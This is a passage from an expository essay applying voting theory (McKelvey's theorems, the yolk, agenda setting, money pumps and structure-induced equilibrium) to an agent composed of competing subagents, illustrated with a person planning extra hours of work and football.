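The path in the table illustrates a general result. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved for preferences based on distance that, if no option is unbeaten, majority votes can lead from any option to any other. Since they can also lead back, all the options belong to a single cycle. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, showed that preferences need not be based on distance. It is enough that each voter has a continuous utility function and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The cycle then still includes virtually every option, even those that everyone likes less than some alternative.

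Norman Schofield's theorem of 1978 concerns where a group can go if it moves continuously, with a majority in favour at every moment, whereas McKelvey's paths jump from one option to another. According to Miller, writers often confuse the two results, although they have quite different consequences in two dimensions. Fatigue and ambition both favour a gradual move from (1, 1) towards the line AB. Once the person reaches (1, 0), moving further down would take them away from both subagents' ideal points, so neither subagent supports it. The person can get to (1, −0.9) only by jumping over the line. Continuous paths in two dimensions therefore stay essentially within the triangle, where no alternative is better for all three subagents.

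An agent that can change its plans only gradually may avoid the worst of McKelvey's result if its options differ in only two respects, but it may not if they differ in more. Feld, Grofman and Miller suggest that limiting the size of each step can stop outward movement altogether in two dimensions but not in three or more.

### How far the disorder can reach

McKelvey's theorems guarantee that a path exists but do not give its length. McKelvey, John Ferejohn and Edward Packel later developed the yolk, a measure of how far a group is from having a stable outcome. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. When all median lines meet in one point, the yolk shrinks to that point, and Plott's condition holds. The larger the yolk's radius, the further the ideal points are from the balance that Plott described.

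Grofman and Feld (1992) explain in *Group Decision Making over Multidimensional Objects of Choice* that, for three ideal points, the yolk is the circle inscribed in their triangle. In the example, the point (1, 1) is one unit from each side, so the yolk has a radius of 1 and its centre is (1, 1), where the person began.

The yolk limits how far out one vote can take the agent. Call its centre c and its radius r, and let x be an option at distance d from c. An option can beat x only if it lies between x and x's mirror image in some median line. Every median line passes within r of c, so the mirror image of c in that line is at most 2r from c. Reflection preserves distances, so the mirror image of x is at distance d from the mirror image of c. The mirror image of x is therefore at most d + 2r from c, and so is every option between it and x. Hence x beats any option that is more than 2r further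 from c than x is.

The path in the table obeys this limit. Its five options lie 0, 1.9, 3.6, 5.3 and 6.3 units from the centre, so no vote moves the person outwards by more than two units. Grofman and Feld use the bound to show that if one option is h further from the centre than another, getting from the inner one to the outer one takes at least h/2r majority votes. Here h is 6.3 and 2r is 2, so no path could have reached (−3.9, −3.0) in fewer than four votes. Returning from there to the centre takes one vote.

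The bound also helps to prove McKelvey's theorem. When the yolk has a positive radius, at least three median lines touch its edge without entering it. For any option, at least one of these lines has that option and the centre of the yolk on the same side. The option's mirror image in that line is further from the centre than the option itself, so an option just short of the mirror image beats the original and is also further out. Repeating this step can take the votes any distance from the centre. Once the latest option is more than two radii further out than the starting option, the bound implies that the starting option beats it, which completes a cycle.

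### Voting in one's head

In *Voting in One's Head as a Source of Nearly Transitive Individual Preferences*, Feld and Grofman (1990) applied this geometry to one person. The usual model gives each person a single ideal point, which makes inconsistent choices impossible. Real people are mostly consistent, but their occasional inconsistencies seem to follow patterns. Feld and Grofman suggested that a person may have several perspectives, each with its own ideal point, and choose whichever option is closer to a majority of those points.

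Such a person has no single best option, but has what Feld and Grofman call a shell, a circle that contains the best option on any line through its centre. The definition uses only the person's preferences. The person has what the paper calls orthogonal preferences if, for every direction, the options they like best on each of the parallel lines in that direction form a straight line at right angles to the parallel lines. The shell is the smallest circle that touches all of these lines of best options. For a person who votes internally by distance, these are the median lines, so the shell is the yolk. The planner of the week has a shell with its centre at (1, 1) and a radius of 1.

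The two-radii bound applies to the shell. If one option is more than two radii further from its centre than another, the person always chooses the closer one. Feld and Grofman also worked out when three options can form a cycle. Draw the circle that passes through all three options, and let d be the distance from its centre to the centre of the shell. Let a be the smallest angle in the triangle that the options form. A cycle is possible only if

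d < r / sin(a/2).

If the options form an equilateral triangle, this means d must be less than 2r, but d can be much larger if they form a triangle with one very small angle.

The cycle from the free afternoon can reappear in the planned week. Suppose the options are one hour of football (0, 1), two hours of work (2, 0), and one hour of work with two of football (1, 2). The subagents rank these plans as they ranked rest, work and play, respectively, so their votes form the same cycle. The circle through the three options is centred at about (1.17, 0.83), so d is only 0.24, while the smallest angle is 37 degrees and the limit is 3.16.

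If each plan included four more hours of work, d would rise to 4.17 and a cycle would be impossible. All three subagents would agree on the first option, the one with the least work and football combined. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a cycle. If the three options are the ideal points A, B and C, d is 1.12 and the limit is again 3.16, but the majority ranks A first, C second and B last.

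In this model, if every member of a group has orthogonal preferences, so does the majority of the group. Dividing the parts into further parts therefore doesn't by itself destroy the bound. Ambition, for example, might consist of several smaller drives that vote among themselves, and the whole person would still have a shell.

Feld and Grofman offered their account as a model and did not test it on anyone's choices. Near-transitive choice is also weak evidence for it, because a person with one ideal point who sometimes misjudges distances would also choose almost transitively, making most of their mistakes between options that are almost equally far away. Repeating the same choices could distinguish the two accounts, because mistakes should vary from one occasion to the next, while an internal majority with fixed ideal points should repeat the same cycle every time.

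### Chaos or near-order?

Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that the early results led some of their colleagues to think a science of politics was impossible, since under majority rule "anything can happen". By the time Feld and Grofman wrote about quibbling voters, a more moderate view had largely replaced this pessimism. A divided person's goals are hardly worth inferring if McKelvey's paths are typical of how minds choose, but if the yolk is what matters, that person behaves much like someone whose ideal point is slightly blurred.

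Both views rest on correct mathematics, so the choice between them depends on which options come up. McKelvey's theorem shows that a sequence of options leading far from the centre exists, but it doesn't show that an agent will meet it. The path in the table needs specific options in a specific order. Such sequences become a real danger if something outside the agent picks the options, though the limits of that danger depend on the rules for making proposals.

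The pull towards the centre matters more when nobody picks the options with a purpose. Ferejohn, McKelvey and Packel showed in 1984 that under most reasonable ways of generating proposals at random, outcomes are concentrated within four yolk radii of the yolk's centre. *Centripetal forces in spatial voting* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1988) adds that if the yolk is small and there are only a few options, one will often beat all the others. This fits simulations in which such a winner turned up nearly every time.

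These results offer the person in the example little reassurance. A circle of four radii around (1, 1) easily contains all three ideal points, so it excludes only plans that nobody would have considered. The two-radii bound does not prevent cycles among the sensible plans near the centre either, as the three options with one or two hours of work or football showed. If an agent has three equally powerful parts whose ideal points are far apart, the bound rules out absurd single choices, but majority rule can still cycle among ordinary ones.

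The case for near-order is much stronger when the yolk is small compared with the distances between the options. An observer who fits a single ideal point to the agent's choices will then place it near the centre of the yolk and predict most choices correctly. In the planned week, that point would be an extra hour each of work and football, which is no subagent's ideal point, so the observer would predict the agent's choices well but be wrong about what its parts want. The predictions would also fail for options at nearly equal distances from the centre, because the agent may have no stable choice among them.

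### When the yolk is small

The size of the yolk depends on how many ideal points there are and how well they balance one another. According to the 1988 paper by Feld, Grofman and Miller, the yolk's radius is never more than half the radius of a circle that contains all the ideal points. It reaches that maximum in the worst case, when three evenly matched parts have ideal points that form an equilateral triangle. In the example, the smallest circle around A, B and C has a radius of 2.5, so the yolk's radius could have been at most 1.25.

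Additional parts help most when they balance one another. If ideal points are spaced evenly around a circle, the yolk's radius is 0.5 times the circle's radius for three points, 0.31 for five and 0.17 for nine, the case that Grofman and Feld illustrate. Adding two ideal points never enlarges the yolk if the line segment between them passes through it.

An imperfect balance can keep a goal almost as steady as a perfect one. When the two extra subagents had their ideal points at (2, 1.5) and (4, 2.9), the last one's wish for six minutes less football was enough to break Plott's condition. By McKelvey's theorem, majority votes could then lead the person anywhere. But the yolk's radius would be only about 0.02, so no vote could take the person more than about 0.04 units further from the yolk's centre. Getting from (1, 1) to (−3.9, −3.0) would take more than 150 votes instead of four. McKelvey's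 theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it depends only on whether a stable option exists, but in practice a person with these five subagents would have a far steadier goal than one with the original three.

Simulations show a similar trend in larger groups. Miller reports that, once there are about a dozen randomly placed ideal points, the expected yolk shrinks as more are added. With several hundred points, its radius is about a quarter of that for most small groups. In *The Almost Surely Shrinking Yolk*, Tovey (1990) proved that the radius tends to zero as points are added if they come from a centred distribution. A distribution is centred if there is a point, its centre, such that every half-plane excluding that point contains less than half of the distribution.

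Without such a centre, adding subagents need not shrink the yolk. If 999 subagents split into three equal camps at A, B and C, the yolk has a radius of 1, the same as with three subagents. Tovey also warned that the theorem concerns very large groups, so it guarantees nothing about small committees. A mind with a handful of competing drives is like a small committee, and whether it is nearly orderly depends on where its ideal points are.

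A different problem arises when the parts form two large camps. Miller describes 435 ideal points in two clusters, with 218 on the left and 217 on the right, roughly the pattern in the modern United States House of Representatives. The yolk is much larger than it would be without the clusters, and it lies against the inner edge of the larger cluster. If one ideal point moved from the left cluster to the right, the yolk would jump to the other side. An agent built this way might appear to have a clear goal for months and then reverse it because one of its 435 parts changed.

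An even number of subagents can also behave differently, because ties become possible. If a fourth subagent with its ideal point at (4, 3) joined the original three, the ideal points would form a rectangle whose diagonals cross at (2, 1.5). No proposal could win three of the four votes against (2, 1.5), so the person would keep that plan once they had it, although some alternatives would tie with it. Miller notes that four voters always have an unbeaten option of this kind, wherever their ideal points lie.

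### What distance leaves out

The yolk results so far assume that each subagent cares only about straight-line distance from its ideal point. Such a subagent considers an hour of football as important as an hour of work, and an hour too many as bad as an hour too few. If all the subagents thought work twice as important as football, one could stretch the work axis and the results would still hold. They may fail when the subagents disagree about how much each activity matters relative to the other.

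Suppose fatigue counts an hour of football as only a tenth of an hour of work. Its ideal point is still (0, 0), but now fatigue and boredom both prefer (0.5, 5.1), half an hour of work and about five hours of football, to the plan at the centre of the yolk. That option is more than four units from the centre, while the bound calculated from the ideal points allows a move of only two. An observer who knew every subagent's ideal point would still underestimate how far one vote could move the person's plan.

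The distance assumption therefore matters more for near-order than for chaos. McKelvey's 1979 theorem covers preferences of many shapes, so dropping the assumption does not remove the cycles. Feld, Grofman and Miller proved their limits only for distance-based preferences, though they expected them to hold in some form for more general ones. With orthogonal preferences, the two-radii bound extends to some agents that have no single ideal point, but not to a fatigue that discounts football in this way.

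A subagent's preference for one activity may also depend on another. Boredom might enjoy football only after a productive morning, so its favourite amount of football would depend on the amount of work, and circles around an ideal point would no longer describe its preferences. Or a subagent may be unable to compare work with football, like the diner's palate that could not compare soup with pie. Distance from an ideal point would then not rank many pairs of plans for that subagent, and we could not use McKelvey's theorems or the yolk to work out how the agent chooses between them.

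## What can whoever orders the options make the agent do?

Four votes took the person from an extra hour each of work and football to almost four hours less work. This required particular proposals in a particular order, which are unlikely to come up by chance, but someone who wanted that result could arrange them. An agenda setter decides which options the parts vote on and in what order. In the simplest models, the setter has no vote and no rivals, and the parts can only accept or reject each proposal.

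In 1976, McKelvey described a setter who knows what every voter wants and makes one proposal at a time. The voters compare each proposal with the current option and pick the one they prefer, without considering what will come next. If every option would lose to some other option, this setter can take the group from almost any status quo to almost any outcome, including one that all the voters dislike.

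### What the setter needs

Feld and colleagues (1989) examine how much this power depends on favourable conditions. The setter has to know the parts' preferences, sometimes very precisely. The first proposal on the path, (1, −0.9), passed because ambition was slightly closer to it than to (1, 1). If ambition wanted six more minutes of football, putting its ideal point at (4, 0.1), it would side with boredom and the proposal would fail. The parts must also be willing to vote for tiny improvements.

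The setter's power also depends on when the status quo is voted on. McKelvey's setter starts from the status quo and doesn't bring it back, whereas parliaments in the British and American tradition normally put it into the last vote. Under that rule, the setter cannot get anything that loses to the status quo, whatever happened in the earlier votes. The setter could still lead the person to (−3.9, −3.0), but the person would then compare it with the status quo, (1, 1), and return there by a unanimous vote. A single well-chosen proposal would therefore serve the setter as well as a series of them.

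The number of proposals also limits how far the outcome can move, because each vote can take it at most two yolk radii further from the yolk's centre. Getting close to that maximum every time requires proposals that swing back and forth across the space, further each time, so limiting the size of each change is a strong protection. If r is the yolk's radius, s the largest change allowed, and d the current plan's distance from the yolk's centre, the bounds in the 1989 paper imply that the next plan can be at most √(d² + 2rs) from the centre. With r = 1 and s = 6, one vote can take a plan from 2 units out to 4, but a plan already 30 units out can get only to 30.2. If the person planning the week never changed the plan by more than 1.5 units at a time, reaching (−3.9, −3.0) would take at least 14 votes instead of four.

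These limits hardly restrict a setter who wants to move the agent towards the centre. Two proposals are enough to reach any plan closer to the centre than the status quo, whatever the size of the yolk.

### Parts that look ahead

McKelvey's voters are also short-sighted. To see what difference foresight makes, suppose a person is spending the evening reading. A company sells a phone game, a step counter and a sleep tracker. It earns the most if the person plays the game, less if they walk, even less if they nap, and nothing if they keep reading. The person has three subagents, whose rankings of these activities follow an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022).

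| Subagent | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | reading | game | walk | nap |
| Health | walk | nap | reading | game |
| Fatigue | nap | reading | game | walk |

All three prefer reading to the game. But if they don't look ahead, the company can move them from reading to the game by suggesting a nap, then a walk, then the game. Health and fatigue prefer the nap to reading, curiosity and health prefer the walk to the nap, and curiosity and fatigue prefer the game to the walk.

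If the company has to announce its whole list of suggestions in advance, the parts can work out where each vote will lead. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast proved in 1984 that a setter in this position cannot get any option that the status quo covers. One option covers another if it beats that option and everything that option beats. Reading, the status quo, covers the game because it beats both the game and the walk, which is the only thing the game can beat. The company therefore can't get the person to play.

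The company can still get the walk. Reading beats the walk but doesn't cover it, because the walk beats the nap and reading does not. The company announces the walk first and the nap second. If the parts reject the walk, the nap will beat reading in the last vote, and if they accept it, the walk will beat the nap. The first vote therefore decides between the walk and the nap, so curiosity votes for the walk although it would much rather read.

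The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. An option belongs to it if it beats every other option directly or through one intermediate option. In the example, the set consists of reading, the nap and the walk. If all the parts prefer one option to another, the less preferred option is never in the set. Feld, Grofman and colleagues proved in *The Uncovered Set in Spatial Voting Games* (1987) that, when preferences are based on distance, the set lies within 3.7 yolk radii of the yolk's centre.

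How much protection this gives depends on the number of parts. Shepsle and Weingast considered the constraint loose, because in their examples the setter could usually get an outcome close to its own ideal point. The 1989 paper objects that those examples had only three voters, and that the yolk is usually smaller when there are more. A person with three strong drives is more like those examples. If the three ideal points form an equilateral triangle, the uncovered set is the entire triangle, so it excludes only plans that are worse for all three drives than some alternative. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, found that one can sometimes narrow the set further, but the 1987 paper shows that this doesn't help with three voters.

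Even this modest protection depends on the form of the agenda. Shepsle and Weingast's setter has to use an amendment agenda, in which the winner of each vote is put against the next proposal. Parliaments also use other forms, and *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* concludes that allowing these forms increases the setter's influence even when the voters look ahead.

### Offers that depend on the last answer

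Few setters have to announce all their proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues study a setter who makes each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote and cannot commit to later ones. The voters know what the setter wants and how many rounds there will be, so they can predict what the setter will propose.

In the example, the company now gets the person to play the game in three rounds. In the last round, it will suggest its favorite among the options that beat the current one: a nap if the person is reading, a walk if napping, and the game if walking. In the first round, it suggests the nap. If the parts accept, the next two rounds lead to the walk and then to the game. If they refuse, the person is still reading with two rounds left, which lead to the nap and then to the walk. The vote on the nap is therefore a choice between the game and the walk, and curiosity and fatigue prefer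 the game. All three parts foresee this outcome, but they still end up with the game, which they all like less than reading.

This result holds when the decision is manipulable, meaning that for every option except the setter's favourite, there is another option that both the setter and a majority prefer. With enough rounds, the setter then gets its favourite, or something very close to it, from any starting point. Ali and colleagues prove that, when preferences are based on distance, decisions are almost always manipulable if the options differ in three or more respects.

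With only two respects, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the region between the voters' ideal points. Suppose a setter wants the person at (−3.9, −3.0), and the person's current plan is fatigue's ideal point, (0, 0). Fatigue rejects every change, so a change passes only if ambition and boredom both accept it. They agree only on plans with more work and more football, which are worse for the setter, so the person keeps the current plan. If the plan also covers a third matter, such as sleep, this protection almost always disappears. The setter gains from including sleep in the decision even if the person already sleeps exactly as much as the setter wants.

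The result depends on there being a last round. Ali and colleagues cite other models in which voters can reopen the decision indefinitely, and the setter has much less power in those. This gives a setter with no real deadline a reason to invent one.

### Take it or leave it

A setter can also gain from a single proposal. Suppose a person could work anything from 0 to 10 hours a day. Fatigue's ideal is 3 hours, boredom's is 5 and ambition's is 7, so boredom is the median. The person currently works 2 hours, and the only employer in town wants 9. The employer can offer 8 hours and refuse to discuss anything else. Boredom's ideal is 3 hours away from both 2 and 8, and ambition's is much closer to 8, so the offer passes by two votes to one if ties count as acceptance.

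This model comes from Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). When the status quo q is below the median m, the setter can get at most 2m − q, which is as far above m as q is below it, or the setter's own ideal if that is lower.

| Hours now | Best offer that passes | Hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
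| 5 | none | 5 |
| 7 | none | 7 |

The worse the status quo is for the median part, the more the setter can demand. Romer and Rosenthal considered officials who want the largest possible budget and can threaten voters with no public service at all. They concluded that most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without voter approval, because this improves what voters get if they reject a proposal.

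Before 1987, an Oregon school district whose voters rejected its budget often fell back on little or no local spending. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's amount. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to threaten voters with the fallback.

The employer would have this power even over someone without inner conflict. A person with a single goal of 5 hours would accept the same offer of 8, and foresight would not help, because there is only one vote. A second employer would help, because it could offer 7 hours and the first would have to beat that offer. The two could keep outbidding each other until the offers reached 5.

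### Charging for the way back

A money pump, by contrast, requires a cycle. The setter can turn the path through the planned week into a money pump by charging a small fee for each change and adding a final proposal to return to the original plan at (1, 1). Suppose each part dislikes the fee as much as being 0.01 units further from its ideal point. The first four proposals still pass, because the smallest gain for any part in the majority was ambition's 0.018 units in the fourth vote. At (−3.9, −3.0), all three parts agree to pay the fee to return to (1, 1). The person is then back at the original plan after paying five fees, worth 0.05 units in all, and the setter can start over.

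The last fee could be much higher. Going back brings fatigue 3.5 units closer to its ideal point, boredom 4.9 and ambition 5.3, so they would all still approve a fee of just under 3.5. The setter would then make nearly all its profit by charging for the return rather than for leading the person away.

The majority also cycles among three ordinary plans: one hour of football, two hours of work, and one hour of work plus two of football. The setter could charge the agent up to about 1.75 units each time around the cycle.

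*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates the idea with a professor's job offers in 1955. The professor can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. When the salaries are close, the professor prefers the higher rank, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because it pays $1,000 more. A dean who charges $20 for each exchange can move him from full to assistant to associate and back to full professor, for a total of $60. Philosophers use such stories to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational. For an agent made of parts, there is also the practical question of whether anything in its structure or surroundings can stop the pump.

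### Can foresight stop it?

In the free-afternoon example, the majority prefers rest to work, work to football and football to rest. Suppose the person is resting. A seller plans to offer football in exchange for rest, then work in exchange for football, and finally rest, for a fee, in exchange for work. If the parts look ahead, they see that taking the second trade would lead them to pay for the third. They prefer football to paid-for rest, so they stop after the first trade and play football, having lost nothing.

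The seller can get around this by asking for the money first. In what Gustafsson calls the Upfront Money Pump, the seller offers to go away for a small fee and leave the person resting. If the person refuses, the seller will offer work instead of rest, and the deal ends if the person accepts. If the person refuses that too, the seller will offer football instead of rest.

In the last vote, ambition and boredom would choose football over rest. So the second vote is between work and football, and fatigue and ambition would choose work. That makes the first vote a choice between paid-for rest and work, and fatigue and boredom choose to pay. The person has paid for an afternoon of rest that would have been free if the parts had turned down all three offers.

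Earlier money pumps of this kind were weak because they assumed that an agent would keep trusting its own rationality even after making an irrational choice. The upfront version needs much weaker assumptions because paying ends the deal. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, presents a pump designed to avoid the same problem. Foresight therefore protects an agent against some sequences of offers but does not remove the vulnerability created by cyclic preferences.

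### Memory and small gains

An agent with memory could also defend itself by refusing to pay for anything it has already given up, so that nobody could charge it for a complete lap. But on the long path, this rule would make the person at (−3.9, −3.0) refuse to buy the way back and be stuck with a plan that all three parts dislike.

A better rule is to refuse any plan that every part likes less than some plan the person had before. The person would then refuse the third proposal on the path, (−3.9, 3.05), because all three parts prefer (1, 1). The setter can still get the person as far as (3.96, 3.05), which means about four extra hours of work and three of football. The plan the person ends up with depends on the order of the offers, so an observer could infer different goals for two people with identical parts.

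Gustafsson argues that such steadfastness isn't rational, because by the last trade the agent can no longer keep the original option for free, and that lost chance shouldn't affect its choice. An agent that refuses a trade it prefers acts against its own preferences, and one that changes its preferences to escape the pump in effect concedes that the old ones were defective. This argument is strong if the agent's preferences already include everything it cares about. It is weaker against an engineer who builds a refusal rule into a system, because the rule can prevent losses whether or not any subsystem has a reason to follow it.

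The simplest defence is for the parts to refuse small gains, and a threshold of a tenth of a unit is enough to stop the long path. Gustafsson replies that anyone who prefers one option to another should be willing to pay some tiny amount for it. Parts that refuse small gains can accept this principle if they have no preference between options that are nearly alike.

But some cycles involve larger gains. In the cycle of three ordinary plans, the smallest gain for any part in the majority is 0.24 units. A threshold high enough to stop that cycle would also make the agent reject many harmless improvements worth almost a quarter of an hour.

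### Do markets protect divided agents?

An agent that can't protect itself may still be safe if sellers compete. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, imagines someone who believes eating an apple will save their life. The mistake costs nothing in an ordinary market, where everyone pays the same price for apples. It is very expensive if the person believes only one farm's apples will work and the farmer knows they believe this.

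Laibson applies this to a person whose parts are the selves of three successive days. Each self gives full weight to consumption today and half weight to consumption on each later day. On day 1, the person wants equal amounts on days 2 and 3 and wrongly expects to still want this on day 2. On day 2, the person wants to consume more that day and makes another trade. The table gives the amounts for the three days.

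| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single trader leaves the person with less on every day, through a series of trades that economists call a Dutch book or money pump. With competing traders, the person ends up where they started. Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive markets no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, if their preferences are separable over time. This holds even if the consumer is completely wrong about their own future behaviour.

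Competition does not prevent every bad result. In another of Laibson's examples, the person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 and trades at fair prices until they have 3, 2 and 1. No trader makes a profit, but all three selves would have preferred the original amounts. Firms may also have little reason to correct customers' mistakes. Laibson cites a finding that only 3% of printer buyers knew the ink cost per page when they bought, and shows that a firm may not win such customers' business by educating them.

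The theorem concerns conflicts between selves at different times. It doesn't cover majority cycles among parts that exist at the same time, though similar reasoning plausibly applies. If one seller demanded 3.5 units for the return to (1, 1), a rival could offer it for less, and competition would push the fee down towards the cost of making the trade. The person might still repeat the same cycle of trades, but would pay little each time. An AI system that gets all its options from one operator lacks this protection, because no rival can undercut the operator.

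### Setters inside and outside the agent

The theorems allow the agenda setter to be part of the agent. In a person, attention influences which options come up, memory supplies options from the past, and planning produces new ones. But calling attention or memory an agenda setter is so far only an analogy. The theorems apply only if the agent's parts vote on the proposals and the setter prefers some outcomes to others, and attention may have no such preferences. If it brings up options regardless of where they lead, it is more like a source of random proposals, which tend to keep outcomes near the yolk's centre.

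Even if the process that sets the agenda has no preferences, it can give power to someone who does. If memory tends to bring up whatever a person saw last, an advertiser who controls what the person sees can influence the agenda.

The analogy is closer for a planner that compares outcomes. Suppose a person's planning part can only make proposals, which their appetites accept or reject by majority vote. If the decision is manipulable and has a deadline, the result of Ali and colleagues implies that the person ends up at or near the planner's favourite option, wherever they started. At each step, the planner can propose its favourite among the options that would pass, and this leads to the same outcome whether or not the appetites look ahead.

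The goal revealed by the person's behavior would then be the planner's goal. It would stay coherent and stable for as long as the planner's preferences did, even if the appetites' majority preferences formed a cycle. Internal agenda control could therefore make a divided agent pursue a single goal, perhaps to the detriment of every part that votes. This follows from the mathematics, but whether any brain or neural network contains such a planner is an empirical question.

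Someone outside the agent can also set the agenda by choosing the order of the questions they ask it. Suppose three language models judge three drafts by majority vote, and the votes form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A user who has them compare two drafts and then compare the winner with the third can make any draft win by saving it for last. Results from voting theory apply literally to this case, as long as each model has a consistent ranking. They are only an analogy for a single language model unless there is evidence that it contains parts that vote.

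The wording of a request can also set the status quo. An assistant told to "book the early flight unless you find a problem" has a different status quo from one asked to choose between two flights. Romer and Rosenthal's result suggests that control over the status quo is valuable even when the agent has only one goal.

Wording can also have a more direct effect. In the moral comparisons by Wasson and colleagues, the result often depended on which option came first. This differs from agenda control in voting theory, where a majority vote between rest and work comes out the same whichever is named first. The limits set by the yolk and the uncovered set assume that the parts' preferences stay fixed while the setter chooses the proposals, so they don't constrain someone whose wording changes the votes.

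## Which internal rules make the agent settle?

If majority votes can lead from almost any option to any other, legislatures should constantly overturn their own decisions, but most of them don't. In 1981 the economist Gordon Tullock asked, "Why so much stability?" and answered that legislators trade votes. But such deals are hard to enforce. Suppose fatigue supports working late on Monday, and in return ambition promises to support a lazy Sunday. By Sunday ambition has already had its Monday, so it has no reason to keep the promise, and the parts of a mind have no court to enforce the deal as companies do.

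The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle looked for the answer in the rules of procedure. In *Estudiando las instituciones* (2007), he recalls that research on the United States Congress had found regular patterns, such as committee members' strong influence on results. It also seemed odd that professional politicians would argue for hours about procedure if it made no difference.

*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) therefore analyzes voting on one dimension at a time. An outcome is a structure-induced equilibrium if the rules allow no alternative that everyone who must agree to the change would prefer. Other options might beat it in a vote, but the rules prevent that vote from being held.

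Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, distinguish preference cycles from voting cycles. If the person with the free afternoon never compares football with rest, an observer will see only two choices, which fit a ranking of rest first, work second and football third. The choices are coherent, but two of the three parts would still rather play football than rest.

### Committees, jurisdictions and amendments

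Shepsle focuses on three features of an organisation. Committees divide the labour, jurisdictions give each committee its own subject, and amendment rules limit how the other members can change a committee's proposal. The terms come from legislatures, but Shepsle intended them to apply to many kinds of organisation.

The example of the person planning the week shows what each feature does. Fatigue's ideal point is (0, 0), ambition's is (4, 0) and boredom's is (0, 3), where the numbers are extra hours of work and football. Suppose ambition and boredom are each a committee of one. Only ambition can propose changes to work, only boredom can propose changes to football, and every change needs a majority. The plan (1, 1) is then stable. Ambition would propose only more work, which fatigue and boredom would reject. Boredom would propose only more football, which fatigue and ambition would reject.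 A majority would approve less work or less football, but ambition doesn't want to cut work and boredom doesn't want to cut football, so neither cut would be proposed.

The same reasoning applies to every plan with zero to four extra hours of work and zero to three of football, so the person keeps whichever of these plans they start with. For example, a person who starts at (4, 3) stays there even though all three parts would prefer (2, 1.5), because that move changes both activities at once and no committee has the right to propose it.

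Jurisdictions also work without committees. If any part can make proposals, but each proposal can change only work or only football, the path that led the person from (1, 1) to (−3.9, −3.0) stops after one step. That first step, to (1, −0.9), changes only football and would still pass. The next step changes both activities, so nobody can propose it.

Once a committee has made a proposal, the outcome depends on whether the other parts can amend it. Suppose the person currently plays an hour less football than usual, and boredom proposes more. If the other parts can amend the proposal, they will change it to the usual amount, which beats every other amount by two votes to one. If they can only accept or reject it, boredom can get almost an hour more than usual, because fatigue and ambition still slightly prefer that to the current amount.

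A rule that permits amendments can also discourage proposals. If the person already plays half an hour more than usual, the boredom subsystem will propose nothing, because the other subsystems would amend any proposal down to the usual amount.

### One issue at a time

If any part can make proposals but each proposal can change only one activity, the week has a single stable plan. Fatigue and boredom both want no extra work, so they outvote ambition on that, and fatigue and ambition outvote boredom on football because both want no extra football. The person therefore settles at (0, 0), fatigue's ideal point, wherever they start and whichever activity they decide first.

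This outcome depends on how the person divides the decision into issues. Suppose they first decide how many extra hours to add, and then how many more should go to work than to football. Fatigue wants a total of zero, boredom three and ambition four, so the median total is three. Fatigue wants a difference of zero, ambition wants four more hours of work than football, and boredom wants three fewer, so the median difference is zero. The person settles at (1.5, 1.5), which beats (0, 0) by two votes to one.

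The new questions turn the axes by 45 degrees. The person could also turn them so that one axis runs along the triangle's longest side, from ambition's ideal point to boredom's. One question is then how much football to exchange for work, at three hours of football for four of work. The other is how much to add of a mixture with three hours of work for every four of football. On the first question, fatigue is the median and wants no exchange. On the second, ambition and boredom both want exactly 1.44 hours of work with 1.92 of football, and they outvote fatigue. This plan also beats (0, 0), because ambition's distance from its ideal point falls from 4 to 3.2 and boredom's falls from 3 to 1.8.

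An observer would therefore infer a different goal for each way of dividing the issues, even though each part's preferences stayed the same. Feld and Grofman (1988) illustrate this in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate* with a university department hiring a colleague. The department could decide first how senior the new colleague should be and then whether to look for a theorist or an empirical researcher. Or it could decide on political outlook and on the breadth of the questions the person studies. The two procedures can lead to different appointments.

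Dividing the issues differently can move the outcome only a limited distance. With two issues at right angles, the outcome lies where two median lines cross. Each line passes within one yolk radius r of the yolk's centre, so the crossing point is at most √2 × r from the centre. In m dimensions the limit is √m × r. In the example, r is 1 and the centre is (1, 1), so (0, 0) is exactly at the limit. If the two axes meet at 60 degrees, the limit rises to 2r, and it grows without bound as the angle approaches zero.

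Feld and Grofman recommend deciding one issue at a time, partly because this always finds the option that beats all others when there is one. When there isn't, the group can still defend its choice on each issue separately, and it may never notice that a majority would prefer some combination of changes.

With three issues, this procedure can leave every part worse off than a compromise would. Suppose fatigue wants only an extra hour of sleep, ambition only an extra hour of work, and boredom only an extra hour of football. Each proposal loses by two votes to one, so nothing changes and every part stays one unit from its ideal point. Adding twenty minutes of each activity would reduce that distance to 0.82 for all three. But if the rules allowed such packages, fatigue and ambition could replace that compromise with half an hour each of sleep and work. This would reduce their distances to 0.71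 but leave boredom further from its ideal point than before, and the cycling could start again.

The order of the votes could also matter if the amount of one activity that a part prefers depends on the amount of another. For example, the boredom part might favour football only after a productive morning.

### Requiring more than a majority

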